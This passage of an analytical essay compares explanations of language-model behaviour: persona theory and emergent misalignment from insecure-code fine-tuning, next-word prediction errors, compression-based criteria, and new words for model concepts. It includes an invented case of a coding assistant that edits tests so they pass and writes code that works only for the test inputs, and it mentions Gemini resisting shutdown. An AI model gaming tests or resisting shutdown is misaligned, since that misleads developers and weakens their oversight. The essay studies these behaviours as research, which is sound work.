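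Consistency is also evidence, so the low share of malicious programmers doesn't settle this. Suppose there are 200 careless programmers for every malicious one, and a careless programmer leaves a hole in half of these tasks while a malicious one leaves a hole in all of them. Someone who has left a hole in one task is still almost certainly careless. But on average, fewer than one of the 200 careless programmers would leave holes in eight tasks in a row, as the malicious one would. So a dataset in which every answer has a hole points towards malice, if the model treats the answers as the work of one person.

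Marks also said that he wouldn't have counted the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against PSM, though it would have been "insane" to count it in favour. This can be consistent with treating its presence as strong evidence for PSM. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 50% chance under PSM and a 5% chance under the other available theories. Seeing it would then favour PSM by 10 to 1, while not seeing it would have counted against PSM by only about 2 to 1 (95% against 50%).

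But nobody wrote down the 50% beforehand. The critic thought Marks was suffering from hindsight bias, and that only a prediction registered before the result could show otherwise. Marks pointed out that he and others had been sceptical of the persona view until emergent misalignment changed their minds, so they hadn't sought evidence for a theory they already held. This answers the charge of cherry-picking well, but it doesn't show what they would have thought if the result had been different.

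An advocate of simulator theory, an older version of the idea, says it did predict the result. More than a year earlier, he had warned that models learn every manipulative trick from human text, and that training with rewards would bring them out. But he was writing mainly about deceit that gets rewarded, which is rather different from insecure code leading to talk of world domination. He admits that nobody guided by the theory ran the experiment first.

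The critic accepted that PSM's supporters would find it harder to explain both possible outcomes in the case of the bird names. If the model had kept answering as a modern person, they would have had to argue that many people today use archaic bird names for fun.

### "Still rare" and "much increased"

The critic also argued that because malicious programmers are so rare, PSM should predict that a model trained on insecure code will still behave well 99% of the time. Frequent malicious answers would then count against PSM. Marks replied that what matters is the change from the original model, and that malicious answers are quite rare even after the training.

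Both descriptions can be true. Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 10,000 characters (0.1%) are malicious, and that malicious characters write insecure code in 20% of tasks while the others do so in 1%. If each character does one task, about 2 malicious characters and 100 others will write insecure code. Malicious characters therefore make up about 2% of those who write insecure code, up from 0.1% of all characters. The critic can say that malice is still rare, Marks can say that it is about 20 times more common, and both can claim that PSM predicts this result.

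The prediction also depends on how much each training example counts:

| Insecure answers that count as separate evidence | Share of malicious characters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 89% |

If each of the many fine-tuning examples counted as separate evidence of this strength, the assistant would be malicious practically all the time, and it isn't. So either the training must have a weaker effect than calculated, or the examples must largely repeat one another. PSM doesn't determine which. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't quite support treating fine-tuning as strict Bayesian updating. Without a rule for how large the update is, PSM predicts the direction of a change but not its size.

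A prediction about direction is still testable if researchers decide beforehand what they will measure and what they will compare it with. In one common measure, a grader scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. PSM would then predict that the share of misaligned answers rises above the shares for both the original model and a model trained on secure code. If the share stayed the same, PSM would be wrong about that dataset.

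*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* used this rule and found no effect from another dataset, "evil numbers", a set of number sequences with sinister associations. Someone who lists such numbers is presumably more likely than average to be unpleasant, so PSM would seem to predict a rise here too. The result comes from a single model and a strange dataset. A supporter could also say that numbers are weak evidence of character, but would then need a way to tell, before training, which datasets are weak evidence.

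### Tests after the theory was published

Several studies from later in 2026 tested PSM or gave results relevant to it. The clearest success is in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). If bad behaviour in one area spreads because it reveals a bad character, good behaviour should spread too. The team took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it to behave safely in just two areas, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer across a broad benchmark, including in areas the team had filtered out of the training data.

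They also wrote the training answers in line with different ethical theories. A model trained only on a narrow set of consequentialist answers, which judge actions by their results, then agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, which judge actions by duties. Predicting this was riskier than predicting that safe behaviour would spread, because a model could easily have become safer without picking up the philosophy behind the answers.

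Evidence from inside models is more mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used SAEs to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. It identified a "toxic persona" feature that is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and steering with it strengthened or weakened the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering previously well-behaved models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

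But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents linked to these features, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content. A supporter of PSM could reply that an answer in a conversation is evidence about the assistant, while a document about a villain is not. This reply fits the theory well, but it's another explanation made after the result was known. Vetter's team conclude that the form of the answers, or the way models phrase things, matters as well as the content.

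The training method also matters. An appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights, with a method that learns only a small correction to them. With identical data, learning the small correction activated a misaligned persona and full fine-tuning did not. PSM alone gives no reason to expect this difference, because both methods used the same evidence about the assistant's character.

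The appendix also reports two experiments whose results seem to point in opposite directions. Removing a persona direction from the activations throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. In a different set-up, steering the model away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%. Training may have pushed harder towards the persona to overcome the steering, and this extra push may have remained when the steering stopped. However, this explanation deserves credit only if it can also predict the result of a new experiment.

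Other studies suggest that PSM is incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six datasets and found that different subjects produced clearly different misaligned characters. PSM allows for this, since different misdeeds suggest different kinds of people, but it makes the idea of a single misaligned persona less useful. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. Some of the strange behaviour would then come from that damage rather than from the character the model is playing.

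### Explanations that leave out characters

Emergent misalignment also has explanations that don't involve characters. Soligo (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on many other subjects to the training data didn't work, so the researchers had to directly penalise changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects.

The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances harmed it less. On this account, models become generally misaligned because the general solution is easier to learn.

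The two explanations may both be right, since a villain character already learned in pre-training could be why the general solution is so efficient. But PSM has trouble explaining why the mixed data failed. Someone who gives bad medical advice and good advice about everything else is most likely just bad at medicine, so under PSM one would expect training on such a mixture to produce that character.

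*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code removes a model's restraint instead of giving it bad intentions. It reports, for example, that the fine-tuned model often gave no answer to ordinary questions that GPT-4o always answered. Unlike PSM, this explanation predicts that a model without any safety training won't show emergent misalignment, because it has no restraint to lose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in such models too, so lost restraint can't fully explain it.

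### What might lie behind the character

PSM leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask. Knowing everything about the assistant character would then not be enough to predict the system's behaviour, because the model could stop playing that character.

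At the other end is the view that the language model is more like an operating system. It runs the character, and all the goals belong to the character.

The "router" view, which lies between these, is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. Both give the user a false impression, but only the first character is lying.

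A commenter proposed testing these views by training a probe on cases where the assistant lies and checking whether it also detects the switching. The test would distinguish the views because they predict different results.

The existing evidence is less decisive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a user's message about a coin toss, where one outcome would lead the user to give it a harmless maths problem and the other a request for help with mass poisoning. It chose the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model chose the two about equally often. So the assistant's preferences affect text that isn't supposed to come from the assistant. Someone who holds the shoggoth view could say that these preferences belong to the model behind the assistant persona, while someone who holds the operating system view could say that the simulation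 of the assistant has spread to the user's text. The three researchers don't think such observations favour either view by much.

PSM can also accommodate behaviour that no person would show. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the language model trying and failing to portray the assistant, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This is plausible for mistakes in counting letters, which is hard for language models. But if human-like behaviour supports PSM and inhuman behaviour is put down to the language model's limits, hardly any behaviour could count against the theory. Claims about those limits need an independent check, such as testing whether the same model can do the task when it isn't playing the assistant.

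The three researchers expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like any character, though they had not noticed this happening in 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says the theory explains many observations, but is pessimistic about relying on personas to keep a superintelligent AI safe.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, sets out a general account of language models that was open to disproof from the start. (A model is autoregressive if it produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text so far.) The researchers reasoned that we should understand a language model through the problem it was trained to solve, as biologists understand an animal through the environment it adapted to. That problem was predicting the next word in text from the internet.

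They predicted from this that a model would do better when the task is common in its training text, when the correct answer is likely text, and when the input is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with one exact answer, where the frequency of a phrase does not affect which answer is correct.

The reasoning again resembles Bayes' rule, with a prior over texts instead of characters. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message, and the letters alone make the right word 10 times as likely as a wrong one. If the wrong word is 50 times as common in that kind of sentence, the model will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. A program that decodes the message letter by letter does not have this bias.

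McCoy's team tested the predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts, though the procedure is the same.

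In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

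Whether the effect shrank depends on the measure, so someone could support either conclusion by choosing the measure that favours it. GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on likely answers as on unlikely ones, while o1 was only about twice as accurate. But the gap in accuracy grew from 38 percentage points to 45.

Models have become far more capable since then, and one that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher exactly. The old scores are a poor guide to what a current assistant can do, but the same kind of error may persist. In 2026 Marks and colleagues still listed bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles among the typical mistakes of language models. We would expect trouble with these riddles under the next-word account, because the familiar answer is much more likely text.

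### Scope, risk and use

PSM covers more, including an assistant's values, its manner and how it generalises from training, while the next-word account mostly addresses accuracy. Neither explains much about the cases the other handles best. PSM can explain the contradictory answer about 3 + 5 only as a failed performance, while the next-word account at least suggests looking at which answers usually follow such questions. But phrase frequency doesn't obviously explain why insecure code is harmless only when it was requested, unless one adds something very like characters.

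McCoy's team took the greater risk with their original predictions, which would have been plainly wrong if GPT-4 had decoded likely and unlikely sentences equally well. When emptiness is measured in bits, such a prediction can gain many bits if it is right because it can lose many if it is wrong.

Their account is harder to refute, and so less informative, when applied to reasoning models. If training shapes behaviour, then training a model to reason should weaken the effects of next-word prediction without removing them entirely. Any remaining effect, whatever its size, would fit the account. To make it as testable as before, its supporters would have to say how much of the effect should survive a given amount of new training.

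PSM has gone the opposite way. Its main evidence was already old when the account was published, but Del Pinal and colleagues have since used it to make predictions that could have failed. Its claims about the direction of effects are now better supported than the critic's objection suggests, but it makes almost no claims about their size.

Both accounts can help people make decisions. A user can learn from the next-word account to distrust a model's answer when the correct one would look unusual, and to have the model run a program where possible. Developers can use PSM by asking what a training example implies about the person who would write it. The experiment with requested insecure code shows that the answer can affect the outcome, since the code was the same and only the users' messages were different. That evidence holds whether a character, a router or a shoggoth is responsible, so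 a developer can use the advice without knowing which one is.

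## Criteria for choosing between explanations

### Conditions of entry and grounds of choice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations in two steps. First, an explanation must qualify as mechanistic by yielding testable predictions and identifying a step-by-step causal chain. It must also refer to real things inside the model and explain the network rather than the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each word from the network's probabilities.

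In one of their examples, researchers sort a model's inputs into groups and predict that the model will treat a new input like the others in its group. This account is testable, and it is short if there are few groups, but it fails this first step because it doesn't show what causes the outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then judge the explanations that qualify by a longer list of virtues. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, being hard to vary, and success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. They count practical usefulness, such as using SAE features to build a classifier, as one type of success on new data.

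This takes usefulness into account, but the proposal still favours compression. The score for being hard to vary already subtracts an explanation's complexity, so simplicity counts twice. Usefulness counts only as a sign of truth, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They measure success on new data by the probability the explanation assigns to those data, regardless of who is using it or why. Rule B, with its eight triggers and eight exceptions, would therefore score higher than the four-condition Rule A on new prompts, even if a help-desk worker had no time to apply Rule B.

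Putting truth first makes sense because the entry conditions then exclude false explanations that only reassure customers. The conditions also apply only to mechanistic explanations. But people who put usability first don't accept that everyone needs a true account of a model's internals. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions, without mentioning anything inside the model. That explanation would fail the first step, though it showed developers what to add to the prompt. So the proposal helps people choose between mechanistic explanations, but it assumes an answer to the wider dispute about whether everyone needs one.

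It also doesn't specify how much of one virtue is worth giving up for another. For example, researchers want a circuit to contain everything that matters for a behaviour and nothing else, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that achieving both isn't always possible.

### The cost of drawing a prediction

The laws of physics fit on a few pages and apply to every chip that runs a chatbot. Together with the exact state of the hardware, they would in principle be enough to predict whether the chatbot will refuse a request, but nobody could do the calculation.

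Description length counts against explaining a model's behaviour by the state of every particle in its hardware, but for the wrong reason. Alice would need an enormous number of bits to send Bob that state. If Bob already had it, her message could be very short, but he still couldn't work out the model's answer. Description length measures only what Alice sends, with no limit on how long Bob takes to unpack it.

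The time a prediction takes also depends on who makes it. A language model uses about two operations per weight to process one token. For a model with 8 billion weights, a person doing one operation per second would need about 500 years per token, while a computer needs a fraction of a second.

Other parts of information theory also don't account for whether anyone can use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepting an enemy's encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

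Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit to the two-part code:

minimise |P| + average of log₂ (1 / P(data)), over programs P that finish within T steps

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. A program that takes too long is out of the running, however short it is. Finzi's team designed the measure to find out how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, but the same limit can be applied to explanations.

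A limit on computing time can make a huge difference to how briefly data can be described. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns 128 random bits into a million. Someone who sees only the million bits could describe them very briefly by finding the seed, but trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ or so possible seeds at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. Finzi and colleagues prove that a fast program can do hardly any better on such strings than listing every bit.

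A time limit can favour a longer description. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. One can predict any future state by applying the rules repeatedly, given enough time. When time is short, it is better to learn about gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, and predict where they will go. A list of such patterns is longer than the rules, but it gives quicker answers.

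A time limit can also reverse the ranking of Rule A and Rule B. With 10,000 prompts, Rule B has by far the shorter total length. But suppose the help-desk worker needs five seconds to check each condition and has 30 seconds per caller. Rule A takes 20 seconds and Rule B can take 80, so Rule A is the shortest description the worker can use. With two minutes per caller, the worker could use either rule, and Rule B would rank first because it is shorter.

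Limiting how long an explanation can take to apply brings compression and usability closer together as standards, because the limit describes a particular user's situation. But people don't work in uniform steps as computers do, so someone would have to measure how long real readers take.

### Accuracy against simplicity

When more accurate explanations are also more complicated, one can still rule out any explanation that is both less accurate and more complicated than another. For example, one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues guaranteed 70.2% accuracy with about 2 million operations. Another guaranteed only 67.5% with about 4 million, so it can be ruled out if these are the only two criteria.

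The remaining explanations form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where gaining accuracy means giving up simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for the best point on it, but the curve doesn't show which point that is. Someone who needs a guarantee of at least 90% needs a much longer proof than someone who can accept 70%.

The two-part code sets the trade-off between a rule's length and its errors by counting a bit used to state the rule the same as a bit used to correct errors. That is right for sending messages, but it doesn't account for the harm that errors cause. Wrongly predicting that a model will refuse to help make a poison could do far more harm than wrongly predicting that it will refuse to give a cooking recipe, even if both errors take the same number of bits to correct.

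Better understanding of a model can make an explanation more accurate without making it longer. Gross's team found that explanations that matched the model more closely tended to give tighter guarantees, even among proofs of the same kind and length. In the clearest case, the closeness of the match accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### Choosing a level of description

The question of how a network learned its weights has several true answers. One is that it was trained with stochastic gradient descent, a general method of reducing errors in small steps. A more specific answer is that it was trained with Adam, a version of this method that sets the size of each step in its own way. An even more specific answer would include the settings for that training run. Geiger and colleagues use this example to show that computations have many levels of description. They hold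 that a good explanation fits its users' goals, limitations and background knowledge.

One question is whether a less accurate explanation can be better than a more accurate one. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. On every input but one, it behaves as if it compared the objects in each pair and then compared the results. It gets the remaining input wrong. A more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that input, would fit the network perfectly.

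The simpler algorithm may still better predict what the network will do with new objects. It also lets us call the wrong answer a mistake, whereas the answer would be correct under an algorithm that included the exception. But someone who expects to meet that input needs to know about the exception.

### New words for unfamiliar concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words to ease the trade-off. They think people and models divide up the world differently, so descriptions in ordinary English will often be either long or inaccurate. A good new word has a useful level of detail. We would hardly ever use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while a word like "thing" applies to everything, so it tells us little.

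In Alice's message, a new word is a new entry in the catalogue. If a pattern combines four conditions at 10 bits each, each mention takes 40 bits. If she defines a word for it once, in 40 bits, each later mention takes about 10. For ten mentions, that reduces the total from 400 bits to about 140.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, but argue that a single word is more usable. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't combine the word with others, as in "houseboat".

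One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, so the model behaves as before when the word isn't used. In one test, researchers asked Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so its average chance of having found the right number after 100 guesses was only about 20%. Adding a new word trained to produce varied answers raised that chance substantially.

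They also trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, the average was 3.2. This suggests that the word captured something about the model's preferences, but not very precisely.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples used to train them. The researchers then asked the model to describe each word and replaced the word in the prompt with its description. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the results varied. A word that made the model say "like" more often closed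 the whole gap, while its description closed only 32%.

This test shows whether a description works for a model, not whether a person would understand it. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini. But a person told that the word meant "lack" would probably not guess that it made answers shorter.

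The team also tried five more complex concepts from AxBench. For four of them, the new word steered the model about as well as a full description in ordinary English. The main gain was therefore brevity, and most of the words stood for concepts that people could already describe. The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts is a study cited by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, in which researchers found new concepts in the play of the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

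### An invented case: a coding assistant that edits tests

Everything in this case is invented, including the numbers. A coding assistant receives programs with bugs, along with automated tests that the corrected programs should pass. In 120 of 1,000 runs, it edits the tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the bug. People offer three explanations:

- **Character:** the assistant cares more about looking successful than about succeeding.
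- **Feature:** a direction in the model's activations becomes active early in a run and leads the assistant to edit the tests. Steering with it changes how often this happens. The direction is active in 130 runs, and the assistant edits the tests in 108 of them.
- **Prompt rule:** the assistant edits tests when the prompt demands that every test pass and doesn't forbid changing them. It did so in 112 of the 400 runs that met both conditions and in 8 of the other 600.

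All three explanations could be true. The prompt might activate the direction, and the direction might be part of how the model represents a character who cuts corners. People still have to decide which explanation to rely on.

Someone who knows only that the assistant edits tests in 12% of 1,000 runs needs about 529 bits to record which runs those were. The prompt rule reduces this to 403 bits and takes about 20 bits to state, if each condition takes 10. The direction reduces it to 177 bits, but it consists of 4,096 numbers and takes 32,768 bits to state at 8 bits per number. The prompt rule therefore gives the shortest total, and the direction would give a shorter one only after about 144,000 runs. The character account doesn't give any probabilities, so we can't score it this way.

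An engineer who has one day to stop the behaviour should first try locking the test files, which requires no explanation. If that works, the prompt rule is of no use to her. If it doesn't, she should start with the prompt rule, because it involves two things she can change and she can apply it before a run begins, whereas she may not have access to the activations.

Suppose she locks the files and the assistant starts writing code that gives the right answers only for the test inputs. The prompt rule didn't predict this, but she might have expected it from the character account. For her, the character account comes second and the feature account last.

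Before release, an auditor has to judge how the assistant will behave with prompts nobody has tried. The prompt rule is the least helpful for this, because it came from changes someone had already thought to make. The feature account may be the most helpful, but not for catching edited tests, since a simple script can list every changed file and the direction missed 12 of the 120 runs. The direction is valuable only if it reveals cheating that the script can't detect. If it doesn't, the auditor should rely more on the character account, which at least gives a reason to look for faked results outside coding.

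A researcher studying training will find the character account most useful, because it connects training examples to behaviour in other areas. A rival explanation is that the assistant has only learned a narrow trick for passing tests. To compare the two, the researcher could fine-tune an earlier version of the model on examples of edited tests. If the character account is right, the model should then fake results in other kinds of work too, unless the prompts in the training examples asked for the edits. If the model has only learned a narrow trick, it should not fake results elsewhere, whether or not the prompts asked for the edits. The researcher could then look for the feature account's direction in copies of the model saved during training, which could help show when the change happened. The prompt rule is the least useful here because it describes only the finished assistant.

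Only the feature account could meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's minimum conditions for an explanation. However, it ranks first only for the auditor, and only if it detects more than the script does.

The same checks apply to all three explanations, though the details differ:

| Explanation | Prediction stated in advance | Baseline | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | With a new instruction not to change tests, at most 8 edits in 200 runs (the old rate would give 56) | Locking the test files | Bugs and programming languages that played no part in finding the rule |
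| Feature | The direction is active in at least 80% of runs with other kinds of cheating, and in few honest runs | A script that lists changed files, and steering with a random direction | Code that works only for the tested inputs |
| Character | After fine-tuning on edited tests, the model fakes results more often in other work | The same model before fine-tuning | Tasks that involve no code |

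More bugs of the same kind would not show whether the direction responds to cheating in general or only to test files. There is some evidence that knowing a model's internals helps with such cases. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which finding the relevant variables inside a model helped predict how it would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

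If the fine-tuned model doesn't fake results in other work, the researcher could still say that it cares about looking successful only when writing code. But that would add nothing to the explanation that the model learned a narrow trick, unless it led to a new prediction.
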